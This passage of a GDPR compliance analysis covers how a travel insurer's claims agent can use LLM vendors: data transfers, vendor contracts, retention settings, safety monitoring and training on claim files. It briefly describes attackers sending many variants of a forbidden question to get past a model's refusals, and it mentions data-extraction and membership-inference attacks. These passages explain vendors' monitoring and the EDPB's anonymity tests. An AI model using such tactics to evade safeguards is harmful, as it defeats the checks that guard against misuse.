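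Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that US agencies collected data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025 (*Latombe v Commission*, T-553/23). It held that the review court had enough safeguards for its independence and that judicial review after collection was sufficient.

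The judgment assessed the framework as it stood in 2023. It did not decide whether the framework has been weakened by later events in the United States, such as the removal in January 2025 of three members of the board that oversees privacy in counter-terrorism work. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington.

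Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The official notice, EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), lists the case as C-703/25 P and shows that he wants the Court of Justice to annul the adequacy decision itself. The Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. An appeal does not suspend the decision, so companies can still rely on it.

Many contracts name standard contractual clauses as a fallback. This is sensible, because in 2020 the Court annulled Privacy Shield with immediate effect but left the clauses valid. But the fallback may also fail if the Court again objects to US surveillance law, because that law would count against the transfer in the impact assessment. In May 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States under such clauses. An insurer that wants to avoid this risk needs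 a model that runs in Europe, operated by a company whose staff outside Europe cannot open the prompts.

### Storage in the EU, processing elsewhere

A vendor that promises to keep data in the EU may mean only the stored copies. The model can still process the data on another continent. According to Microsoft's notice about Excel and PowerPoint, Claude processed data outside the EU Data Boundary, but no customer data were stored there.

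Chapter V applies even if the vendor keeps no copy of the data. If the certificate goes to a company in Virginia that runs the model and deletes the text a second later, it has still gone to a third country, and the insurer needs a legal route for the transfer. Short storage does reduce the risk of a leak or an official demand for the data, so it belongs in the impact assessment.

Even if the model runs in Frankfurt, the EDPB regards remote access from the US as a transfer, such as when an engineer at the vendor's US parent can open the prompts to investigate a fault. If no one outside the EU has access, a European subsidiary can process the claim without a transfer, even though its parent is American. A US authority might still order the parent to produce the data. The EDPB wants controllers to consider this risk when they decide whether the subsidiary offers sufficient guarantees under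 Article 28.

The agent's tools need the same check. Microsoft's product terms state that customer data leave the customer's geographic boundary when a developer connects an agent to Bing through Microsoft's search grounding service. Even if the insurer chooses a European region for both storage and the model, the agent could still send the claimant's name abroad in a web search.

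## What do model vendors' contracts promise?

An insurer that buys model calls directly from OpenAI or Anthropic normally accepts the vendor's standard contract. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, and customers in the European Economic Area sign it with OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. Anthropic's European customers also contract with an Irish company, under the *Commercial Terms of Service*, which incorporate Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*. The tracking service ConductAtlas dates the commercial terms it captured in May 2026 to 17 June 2025. Anthropic's addendum is undated, so the insurer should save a copy of the version it accepts.

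These agreements leave out much of what the insurer needs to know. Most retention periods appear only in help articles and technical documentation, which a vendor can edit more easily than a contract. The table combines information from the contracts and the documentation for the API, the interface the insurer's software uses to send requests to a model, as of early December 2026.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
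|---|---|---|
| Role the vendor claims | Processor | Processor |
| Training on business data | Only if the customer allows it | Only if the customer allows it |
| How a customer can allow it | Opt in to sharing data | Submit feedback, or turn on "Development Partner Mode" |
| Default retention | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; some features store data for longer | Up to 30 days; some features store data for longer |
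| Grounds for keeping data longer | Legal duty, or protecting the service or other people from harm | Legal duty, or enforcing the usage policy: up to 2 years for flagged content |
| Main gaps in zero data retention | Stored conversations, files, batches, hosted agents | The same, plus code execution, flagged content and the newest models |
| Human review of flagged content | Possible, but normally not under zero data retention | Possible, by a small group of approved reviewers |
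| New sub-processors | 30 days to object | 15 days to object |

Both vendors promise to process personal data only on the customer's instructions. OpenAI's agreement also limits the processing to delivering the service. But OpenAI says it needs its abuse logs to enforce its own usage policies. That purpose is hard to reconcile with the limit, which supports treating OpenAI as a controller for its abuse monitoring.

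### Where the standard terms fit the insurer badly

The first problem is the medical certificate, because the contract has to list health data. OpenAI writes in the schedule to its agreement that no sensitive data are intended to be transferred unless a user includes them "unexpectedly". Anthropic's schedule lists "None" under special categories of data. Our insurer predictably sends health data with almost every medical claim.

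Both vendors accept medical work and offer separate arrangements for customers covered by HIPAA, the US law on health records, but these arrangements do not correct the description that the GDPR requires. The insurer should ask for an amended schedule. If the vendor refuses, the insurer could extract the dates and the finding "unfit to fly" on its own machines and send only those, although that finding is still health data.

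Anthropic's sources also differ on storage. According to its developer documentation, Anthropic doesn't store data by default for most models, but *How long do you store my organization’s data?* allows up to 30 days for deletion. Both can be true if Anthropic deletes most data much sooner, but the insurer should state 30 days in its records and privacy notice.

Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit it from training models on customers' content, but let it use any feedback customers provide. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when an employee clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in its office products, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic first removes the identifiers of the user and the customer, but the conversation is still not anonymous if, for example, a claims handler has pasted in a certificate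 with the claimant's name on it.

The insurer's agent calls the API, which has no thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, so the risk comes from staff who also use Claude in their browser. An owner of the company's account can turn the buttons off with the "Rate chats" setting. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the much broader Development Partner Mode allows Anthropic to train on the data that the customer submits, so the insurer should limit who can turn it on.

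The rules on sub-processors favour the vendor. OpenAI may announce a new sub-processor in a blog post, and it emails only customers who subscribe. The EDPB may not consider a blog post sufficient notice. If OpenAI and the customer cannot resolve an objection, either may end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees. Anthropic promises reasonable notice and good-faith talks, and treats silence after 15 days as consent. Neither agreement requires a new sub-processor to wait until the objection period ends before receiving data.

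### Google, Mistral and models sold through Amazon

Google's Gemini Developer API stores each request unless the software sets a parameter called "store" to false, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. On Vertex AI, Google's platform for larger businesses, zero data retention requires an amendment to the data processing agreement. Relying on a setting for each request is risky for an agent, because later calls repeat the earlier history. If a programmer forgets the parameter in just the last of six calls, the stored request may contain the certificate and everything that followed. The insurer's framework should therefore set "store" to false in every request automatically.

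Mistral is based in Paris, so buying from it directly may let the insurer avoid transferring data to the United States, as long as Mistral's hosting companies and other sub-processors also keep the data in Europe. Even with a European vendor, the insurer needs an Article 28 contract that mentions health data and has to ask the same questions about logs, training and feedback.

Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud company AWS, sells access to models from several developers. When the insurer uses Claude there, AWS is normally the processor, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Anthropic's service terms add that Anthropic has no technical access to what customers send or receive on Bedrock. An insurer that already keeps its claim files with AWS might choose Bedrock because it adds no new recipient.

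Models that Anthropic designates as "Covered Models", which include its most capable ones, are an exception. For these, the service terms allow Anthropic to retain data and review them for safety, even when the customer uses a cloud platform. Anthropic states that it does so on the customer's behalf, under its own data processing agreement, and the customer must confirm this to the cloud provider. The retained data stay in AWS's environment, but the insurer still has a second processor, which belongs in its records and privacy notice.

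The insurer cannot rely on product names to tell which company is the processor, so it has to match the exact product on its invoice to the right contract. Anthropic is the processor for every model on "Claude Platform on AWS", which is a different service from Bedrock. Google Cloud likewise offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages.

### How one wrong account or key changes the insurer's position

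Business terms do not cover an employee's private subscription. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to its products for individuals. According to its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic may act as a controller when someone uses Claude as a consumer and can be a processor for commercial customers.

Anthropic changed its rule on consumer data in 2025. As Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports, it had previously trained on consumers' conversations only if they agreed. From late September 2025, it could do so unless they turned the setting off. Opting out has exceptions too. ConductAtlas quotes a clause under which Anthropic still trains on conversations that the user gives feedback on, or that its systems flag for safety review. If the user allows training, Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years, according to Anthropic's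 *How long do you store my data?*

The same certificate can therefore end up under very different terms:

| What the employee uses | Anthropic's role | Training | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company key with zero data retention | Processor | No | None after the answer, with exceptions |
| Company key without it | Processor | No | Up to 30 days |
| Personal account, training turned off | Controller | Only on feedback and flagged content | Until deletion, then up to 30 days |
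| Personal account, training allowed | Controller | Yes | Up to 5 years |

The legal position changes most between the second and third rows, because in the third the insurer discloses health data to another controller, probably without a legal basis or an Article 9 exception.

This can also happen with coding tools. Claude Code runs under business terms when a developer uses a company API key, and under consumer terms when she signs in with her own Pro subscription. If she tests the insurer's software with real claims, she may see no reminder of which terms apply.

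OpenAI makes a similar distinction. It offers its data processing agreement for ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, according to a passage quoted by ConductAtlas. OpenAI's separate *Europe privacy policy* (2026) covers the personal data the company collects and uses about individuals in Europe.

Using the wrong company key is less serious, but it can still make the insurer's documents untrue. Anthropic enables zero data retention separately for each organisation, its term for a customer account. If the insurer opens a second account for a new team, the setting does not carry over. OpenAI lets customers set retention for each project, so one project can keep logs while another does not. If the insurer says in its privacy notice that the vendor stores nothing, using a key from a project that keeps logs makes the notice false.

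The insurer cannot easily blame the vendor for this. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer's settings are part of its documented instructions, and the customer is responsible for choosing retention periods that comply with the law. If the insurer leaves storage on, the agreement treats that as an instruction to store the certificate.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention is not a standard setting at either company. Customers must apply for it, and the vendor decides whether they qualify.

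OpenAI offers approved customers two levels of control over data retention. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse logs, except in rare cases involving images and files, but features that store data still store it. Zero Data Retention also overrides the "store" parameter, so a programmer cannot save an answer by mistake. An insurer that wants OpenAI to process its data in Europe needs one of these levels, or one of two newer arrangements with more safety monitoring. OpenAI charges 10% extra for regional processing on eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

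Neither company applies zero data retention to features that have to remember something between requests:

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | Until deletion | In memory, for up to 1 hour after last use |
| Uploaded files | Until deletion or expiry | Until deletion or expiry |
| Batches (many requests processed together later) | Until deletion | 29 days |
| Agents hosted by the vendor | Until deletion | Until deletion |

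These features usually remain available after the insurer has obtained a zero data retention arrangement, but the arrangement does not cover data processed through them. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its API to block requests that use these features.

How long a vendor keeps data therefore depends partly on which features the insurer uses. Zero data retention can cover a certificate included in the request itself, but if the insurer uploads it through Anthropic's Files API to refer to later, the file stays until someone deletes it or it expires. For background tasks, OpenAI writes the response to disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can retrieve it. Agent memory can be compatible with zero data retention, but only if the insurer stores the notes itself, as it does with Anthropic's memory tool.

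A routine upgrade can make a tool ineligible for zero data retention. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool filter results by running code, which can leave data on Anthropic's servers for up to 30 days. These versions are eligible only if a developer turns the filtering off. The tool still searches the web, so the insurer could easily miss the change.

Other exceptions concern safety and the law. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years, and the scores its safety systems assign them for up to seven years. It keeps the results of these safety checks even under its zero-retention agreements. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected matches for human review. The scan will rarely flag a holiday insurer's images, but it could mistakenly flag a medical photograph of a child.

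### New models that require storage

In June 2026, Anthropic began to require that data sent to its most capable models be retained for at least 30 days. *Covered Models* lists six: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (designated on 9 June), version 5.1 of both (31 August) and version 5.2 of both (9 November). Under Anthropic's service terms, this minimum overrides earlier promises of zero data retention.

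According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company stores conversations because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one works, and each might look harmless alone. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. When a safety system flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

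The reason is sound, but the retention benefits Anthropic and the public more than it benefits the insurer. Even a travel insurer with no part in any attack must leave a month of medical certificates with the vendor. The GDPR would require the insurer to explain why it needs this particular model. An older Claude model can probably read a certificate and add up hotel bills, and it is still available with zero data retention.

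The insurer should at least notice this change. If its account has zero data retention, requests to Claude Fable 5 return an error until someone turns on 30-day storage for that part of the account and accepts the terms. This is much safer than the web search upgrade, which returns no error.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls, and automated systems examine them for patterns across requests. If these systems find a risk, OpenAI receives a signal about the type of activity but does not see the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), published the day OpenAI announced the system in August, contrasts this policy with Anthropic's.

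However, after written notice, OpenAI can replace zero data retention for a particular model and customer with one of two alternatives. Under "Private Retention", it keeps encrypted logs that its staff do not review unless the law requires them to. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read content that its systems flag. The insurer should make sure such a notice reaches its data protection officer. If it goes only to the developer who opened the account, the insurer may keep telling customers that OpenAI stores nothing.

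Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, describes a system that also lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and send their findings to the customer, whose staff can review them. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications, but Anthropic may change or withdraw this option.

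Customer-controlled storage, the customer's own encryption keys and fully automated review are separate options, and the insurer has to turn on the ones it needs. The system also limits what the insurer can build, because Anthropic's hosted agents do not run under it.

These systems reduce what the vendor holds, but the insurer's cloud account now keeps a copy of the certificate for safety monitoring, in addition to the one in the claim file. As the controller, the insurer must justify keeping that copy, limit who can open it and delete it on time. Monitoring may also affect the vendor's role. Anthropic looks more like a processor if the insurer's staff review the alerts and decide what to do, and less like one if Anthropic still decides what counts as misuse and acts on it for its own purposes.

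### The *New York Times* preservation order

A court order can override a vendor's promise to delete data. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output logs as possible evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

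The order affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without zero data retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the university version ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, which the judge confirmed in October. The logs already preserved remained available for the lawsuit, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from certain accounts the newspaper identified.

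For four and a half months, an insurer with an ordinary API account could therefore not count on OpenAI's 30-day limit, even under the business terms. If the agent had drafted a decision mentioning dengue fever in June, OpenAI would have had to keep the draft because of a dispute about newspaper articles. Whether the order covered a business customer depended on the product and the retention setting.

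OpenAI's documentation allows for such a case, because the 30-day limit applies "unless longer retention is required by law". Its current data processing agreement also allows processing outside the customer's instructions if "applicable law" requires it. The equivalent exception in Article 28 mentions only the law of the EU or a member state. In Opinion 22/2024, the EDPB accepted that a contract may use broader wording, but added that this does not release the processor from its duties under the GDPR. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose data is not enforceable in the EU merely because the court issued it. A vendor may therefore have to obey a US order that does not excuse it from European rules.

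The preservation order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. A similar order could require Anthropic to keep data from its newest models for months instead of the usual 30 days. If the monitoring data is in the insurer's own cloud account, a court would probably have to direct its order to the insurer or its cloud provider instead.

### What a customer can check

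The insurer can check its own retention settings in Anthropic's privacy controls and in OpenAI's data retention tab, which covers the whole account and each project. It should check both whenever it adds a project, key or model. By sending made-up claims as a test, the insurer can also find copies that appear in the vendor's dashboards, but not those in the vendor's internal logs.

A customer depends on auditors to check the vendor promises it can't verify itself. Anthropic makes SOC 2 Type II reports available, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Such a report can show that the vendor restricts access to its systems, and that its deletion process runs if the auditor tested it. It will not normally show whether the vendor deleted a particular claimant's certificate or used any customer's prompts as training data.

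Both agreements also let the customer do its own audit, normally no more than once a year and at its own expense. Anthropic allows another audit sooner if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires it. OpenAI may offer a summary of existing audit reports instead, where the law permits. A small insurer could hardly audit OpenAI in practice, and even a bank's auditors would struggle to prove that a piece of text never influenced a model.

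Human access is somewhat easier to monitor. Eligible customers using Anthropic's newest models can get logs showing when Anthropic staff accessed their data. Without such logs, the insurer may never find out that someone has read a claimant's certificate, because neither vendor's standard data processing agreement requires the vendor to report an authorised safety review.

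## When may personal data be reused to train a model?

OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' data unless the customer allows it. The insurer therefore has to know whether it could lawfully give permission, and the same question arises if it wants to train its own model on past claims. Under the GDPR, the answer depends on whether training is compatible with the purpose for which the insurer collected the data, and whether the insurer has a legal basis for training. Training on the medical certificate also requires an exception under Article 9.

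### What makes a new purpose compatible

Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), requires the controller to have specified, explicit and legitimate purposes by the time it collects the data, and prohibits further processing that is incompatible with those purposes. If the insurer rereads the certificate because the claimant disputes the payment, its purpose is still to handle her claim, so the question of compatibility doesn't arise.

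A controller with a different purpose can ask for consent or rely on a law that permits the change. Otherwise it has to weigh the factors in Article 6(4), which include:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the data subject
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they include special category data
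- the possible consequences for the data subject
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation

Scientific research and statistics count as compatible purposes if the controller applies suitable safeguards. This will rarely help a company improving a commercial product. The EU data protection authorities' *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026) notes that product development can support innovation without being scientific research.

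*Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (*Digi*, C-77/21), a 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU, shows how the factors work. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server failure in April 2018. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" told the company he had accessed data on around 322,000 people. Digi then deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian regulator fined it 100 million forints (about €248,000) for keeping the copy for nearly 18 months without any purpose.

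The Court looked for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the two purposes. It found one, because errors in the customer database could disrupt the service that subscribers had paid for. Customers could expect such tests, and the Court saw no sign that the data were sensitive or that the tests had harmed anyone, although it left the final check to the Hungarian court. But Digi had to delete the copy once it had finished testing, and its explanation that it had forgotten made no difference.

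Lawyers differ on how strict the test is. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, meeting just one factor may be enough. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), writing about machine learning, describe a framework that permits a change of purpose only under narrow conditions. In *Digi*, the Court considered all five factors together, so a controller that relied on only one would take a risk.

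### Why the legal basis is a separate question

Compatibility is a relationship between two purposes. A legal basis is one of the six grounds in Article 6(1), such as a contract or legitimate interests, and a controller needs at least one to process data.

A use can pass one test and fail the other. The insurer has a real commercial interest in offering health insurance to everyone who claimed for dengue fever, but that interest does not make the mailing compatible with handling their claims. Testing the agent may be a compatible purpose, but the insurer would have no legal basis for copying 10,000 files if 100 would do, because most of the copies would be unnecessary.

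Regulators disagree about whether processing personal data for a compatible new purpose needs its own legal basis. Recital 50 of the GDPR states that it needs none apart from the one that allowed the collection. The ICO's general guidance follows this approach, telling organisations that they may not need a new legal basis if the new purpose is compatible. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, took a stricter view in 2013 under the earlier directive, requiring both compatibility and a legal basis.

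*Digi* does not fully settle whether reuse needs its own legal basis. The Court held that all processing must comply with the principles in Article 5 and satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6, but the original legal basis might satisfy that condition. The insurer can avoid the dispute by recording a legal basis for each new use. Contract is a weak basis for training, since the insurer can pay the claim without training a model. Consent to one purpose does not extend to another, so the remaining option is usually legitimate interests.

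### Legitimate interests in three steps

In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI models, because Europe's regulators had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and use AI models if they meet three conditions. It left national regulators to assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

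A **legitimate interest** must be lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include detecting fraud and developing a chatbot to assist users. "Helping staff to draft decisions on travel claims" would qualify more easily than "improving our AI".

Training on personal data is **necessary** only if it serves the interest and no less intrusive method would achieve it. If a model that involves no personal data would work, using personal data is not necessary. The insurer could test this by training one version on invented claims and another on real ones, then comparing their accuracy. If the invented claims work just as well, the insurer does not need the real ones.

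Under the balancing test, the data subjects' interests must not override those of the controller. Relevant factors include the type and amount of data, the risk of harm, any benefit to the people concerned, and whether they are customers or strangers. Their reasonable expectations matter a great deal, and a line in a privacy policy is not enough to create them. The EDPB also distinguishes between using a person's data to adapt the service for that person and using it to change the service for everyone.

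The last distinction matters because most training improves a service for everyone. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), which the EDPB cites, the Court of Justice accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this could override the interests of Facebook's users, given the scale of the processing and because users could not reasonably expect it.

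If the balancing test goes against the controller, the controller can add safeguards. It might replace names with fake ones, or offer an unconditional opt-out before training starts. It could wait between building the dataset and using it, so that people have time to object. It could also let people report when the model reproduces their data. The EDPB does not count measures that the GDPR already requires as safeguards.

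People have a right to object whenever a company relies on legitimate interests, though the company may refuse if it has compelling reasons. An objection is much easier to respect before training, because deleting a row from a dataset takes seconds, while removing its influence from a trained model may require retraining it.

### Why health data are harder to use

Legitimate interests can justify using the claimant's hotel receipts, but they do not lift the Article 9 ban on processing her diagnosis. The ban also covers the rest of the file if the insurer cannot separate the health data from it.

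The exceptions that allow the insurer to read the certificate when handling the claim do not easily extend to training. The exception for establishing or defending a legal claim covers the claimant's own case, not training a model for future cases. Under the Irish rule on insurance, the insurer would have to show that training is necessary and proportionate for a policy, which is difficult if it has already paid the claim. Another exception covers data that a person has manifestly made public. According to the EDPB, this depends on whether the person clearly intended to make the data accessible to the general public, and someone who emails a certificate to her insurer does not intend that.

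Explicit consent is the clearest route. The insurer would have to ask about training separately and could not make payment depend on the answer. The claimant's consent would not cover data about her friend, whose messages might mention the friend's own illness.

It is usually better to leave medical claims out. Deleting only the certificate is not enough, since the email mentions dengue fever and the decision records that the claimant was unfit to fly. The insurer could instead train on claims for lost luggage and delayed flights, after filtering the free text for health details.

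### Three uses of the same claim file

The insurer might want to use the file to check the agent's errors or to fine-tune its own model, which means training an existing model further on the insurer's examples. The insurer might also be asked to share the file with a vendor that is training a general model for all its customers. The table applies the Article 6(4) factors to these uses.

| Factor | Checking the agent's errors | Fine-tuning the insurer's model | Training a vendor's general model |
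|---|---|---|---|
| Link to handling claims | Close: errors affect the service customers paid for | Looser: mainly benefits future customers | Almost none |
| Context | Customers expect an insurer to check its work | Some may expect it if the insurer tells them clearly | Customers would not expect it |
| Nature of the data | Includes health data unless removed | Includes health data unless removed | Includes health data unless removed |
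| Consequences | Few, if access is limited | The model may reproduce details to staff | The model may reproduce details to strangers |
| Safeguards | Small sample, prompt deletion | Redaction, opt-out, internal access | Mostly under the vendor's control |
| Compatible? | Probably | Arguable | Probably not |

Suppose the agent has been miscounting hotel nights. The insurer copies 100 files in which claims handlers corrected the total, changes the agent's instructions, and runs it on the files again. This closely resembles *Digi*, and legitimate interests should provide a legal basis. The main difference is the health data. The agent does not need the certificates to count hotel nights, so the insurer should remove them and any mention of illness from the copies.

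If the agent has been misreading the certificates themselves, the insurer needs an Article 9 exception for the test unless it uses invented certificates. It can argue that the exception for handling claims also covers checks needed to handle them correctly, though that argument is stronger for open claims than for closed ones. In either case, the insurer must delete the copies when the test ends. It also shouldn't use the same files to rank its claims handlers by how often they overrule the agent, because monitoring staff is a separate purpose that needs its own assessment.

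Fine-tuning is harder to justify. It serves the same line of business, but the claimant has already received her money and gains little from a model that handles next year's claims. Digi was repairing a service its existing subscribers used, whereas our insurer would be building something new from claimants' data. The effect also lasts longer, because the insurer can delete a test copy but cannot easily remove one file's influence from a model.

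The insurer can improve its position by telling customers about the fine-tuning before it collects their data, letting them opt out, and removing the names of claimants, companions and doctors. It could then reasonably argue that fine-tuning on luggage and delay claims is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, and that legitimate interests cover it. A regulator could still object to the use of luggage claims if invented ones would have worked equally well. The insurer probably cannot fine-tune on medical claims without explicit consent.

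A vendor's general model, which may be used for tasks as different as writing software and translating recipes, has no specific link to a missed flight from Phuket. A customer who sends her insurer a medical certificate would not expect it to be used to train such a model. The vendor's commercial interest in training, even if strong, does not make the insurer's disclosure compatible. If it trained on the data, the vendor would also no longer be acting only as the insurer's processor.

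The claimant could give explicit consent for her own data. The insurer would then have to remove everything about her friend and the doctor, or obtain their consent too. It could freely share information that is truly anonymous, such as the average price of an extra hotel night.

Personal data can also end up being used for training by accident, for example through the feedback buttons in Anthropic's office products. An assessment that covers only planned training projects would miss this.

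### When is a trained model anonymous?

After the insurer deletes the dataset it used to fine-tune its model, the GDPR still applies to the model if the model contains personal data.

A language model's parameters are numbers that represent statistical relationships in the training data, rather than claim files stored in rows. According to the EDPB, personal data can still remain "absorbed" in them, and researchers have extracted such data from some models. The EDPB therefore does not consider every trained model anonymous. A model trained to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, clearly is not.

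For other models, two risks must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used: that someone extracts personal data directly from the model, and that the model outputs such data in answer to a query, whether or not the user wanted it. The assessment covers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who gain access by mistake. A model that only the insurer's staff can use may therefore need less testing than one that anybody can download.

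A company that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB suggests that regulators examine how the developer chose and filtered the data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. It also suggests checking how well the model withstood known attacks, such as membership inference, in which someone tries to find out whether a particular person's data were in the training set.

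The insurer could ask its model which customer missed a flight from Phuket because of dengue fever. If the model outputs the right name, it is not anonymous. If it outputs no name, a differently worded question might still extract it. The EDPB likewise treats a passed test as evidence only that the model resists that particular attack. If the documentation does not show that anonymisation worked, a regulator may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

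Hamburg's regulator, by contrast, had argued earlier in 2024 that large language models store no personal data, according to gdpr.blog.hu's *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024). On this view, people could request access to a system's inputs and outputs, or have them deleted, but would have no such rights over the model itself. This is hard to reconcile with models that reproduce their training data, and the EDPB's case-by-case approach deals with those better. Hamburg's view does have the advantage of being simple, and a parameter does not look like a record about anyone.

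The EDPB is updating its test for anonymity. In 2024 it relied on a 2014 opinion, under which the test is whether someone can single out a person, link records about her or infer information about her. Its draft guidelines on anonymisation from July 2026 revise this framework. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, says in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) that the draft takes account of *EDPS v SRB*. Secure Privacy's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for generative AI* lists the new criteria as no record isolation, no linkage and no inference, assessed separately for each relevant company or person. A model might therefore be anonymous for a customer who sees only its answers, but not for the vendor that holds its parameters.

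### Using a model that someone else trained unlawfully

The insurer's vendor may have trained the model without a legal basis, even if the insurer itself did nothing wrong. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, the consequences depend largely on whether the model still contains personal data.

If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the operation of the model itself. The earlier breach then does not affect whether the insurer may use the model to process its customers' claims, but the insurer must still follow the GDPR when processing those claims.

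If the model contains personal data, the deployer must carry out an appropriate assessment before using it. The deployer should ask where the training data came from, whether they included data from a breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. It cannot plausibly ignore a published decision against its vendor. How thorough the assessment must be depends on the risk to the people whose data trained the model. If the deployer relies on legitimate interests, it must also weigh the unlawful training in the balancing test.

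The EDPB describes a deployer that acquires the model and processes the data in it. This description clearly fits an insurer that runs a downloaded model on its own servers. It fits less well when the vendor keeps the model and only returns answers. Even then, the insurer must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees, so it should ask the same questions. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* warns that deployers can face enforcement if they skip this assessment.

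The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare that those systems comply with EU data protection law. A regulator may take that declaration into account, but it is not conclusive. The insurer's claims agent probably isn't high-risk, so its vendor may not have one.

A regulator can fine the developer, restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase some or all of the training data. It can also order the developer to erase the model if that is proportionate. The insurer would then lose the model its agent relies on, perhaps at short notice. The insurer should test a replacement in advance, particularly if a regulator is already investigating the vendor. National law can add limits. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the data protection rules.

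### Do the web scraping guidelines apply to customer data?

Vendors train general models largely on text that software has collected from public websites, which is called web scraping. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on web scraping, Guidelines 03/2026, and the consultation ran until 30 October, according to Persónuvernd's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping*. The guidelines do not cover an organisation's own data, though the EDPB says the GDPR still applies to it, so they do not directly answer our insurer's question.

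Purpose limitation applies to scraping too. Opinion 28/2024 already called for some detail about a model's purpose, including its type, expected functions and known context of use. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the new draft also addresses how a developer can describe its legitimate interest before it has decided what a general-purpose model will be used for.

The EDPB suggests that developers minimise personal data by first considering synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real data. They should set precise criteria for what to collect, filter out certain categories, and avoid websites that clearly object to scraping. Afterwards they can remove or replace any personal data that remains. The insurer could similarly consider invented claims first, then select only the claim types it needs, and finally remove names and health details.

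Other parts of the guidelines apply less easily to the insurer, because they address difficulties it does not have. A scraper may be unable to contact millions of strangers, so it may not have to inform each of them individually. According to Slaughter and May, the same difficulty effectively rules out consent for scrapers. The insurer has its customer's email address, so it can both inform her and ask for her consent.

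The rules on health data also depend on how the developer obtained the data. The EDPB believes that the Court's judgment in *GC and Others* (C-136/17), about search engines, may help a developer that scrapes data and collects a few sensitive items despite measures to prevent this. The insurer asked for the medical certificate, so it could hardly claim that it collected the diagnosis incidentally. The judgment might help the insurer only if a stray health detail remained in a luggage claim after careful filtering.

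Some critics think the draft guidelines are too lenient even on scraping. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, considers scraping for AI training nearly always illegal and wants the EDPB to state more firmly when it is. It also objects that the guidelines omit data brokers that build datasets for several purposes and sell them on.

### How the Digital Omnibus could change the rules

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would change several of these rules. A new Article 88c would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, as PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* explains. A new exception in Article 9(2)(k) would cover some special category data that end up in AI systems.

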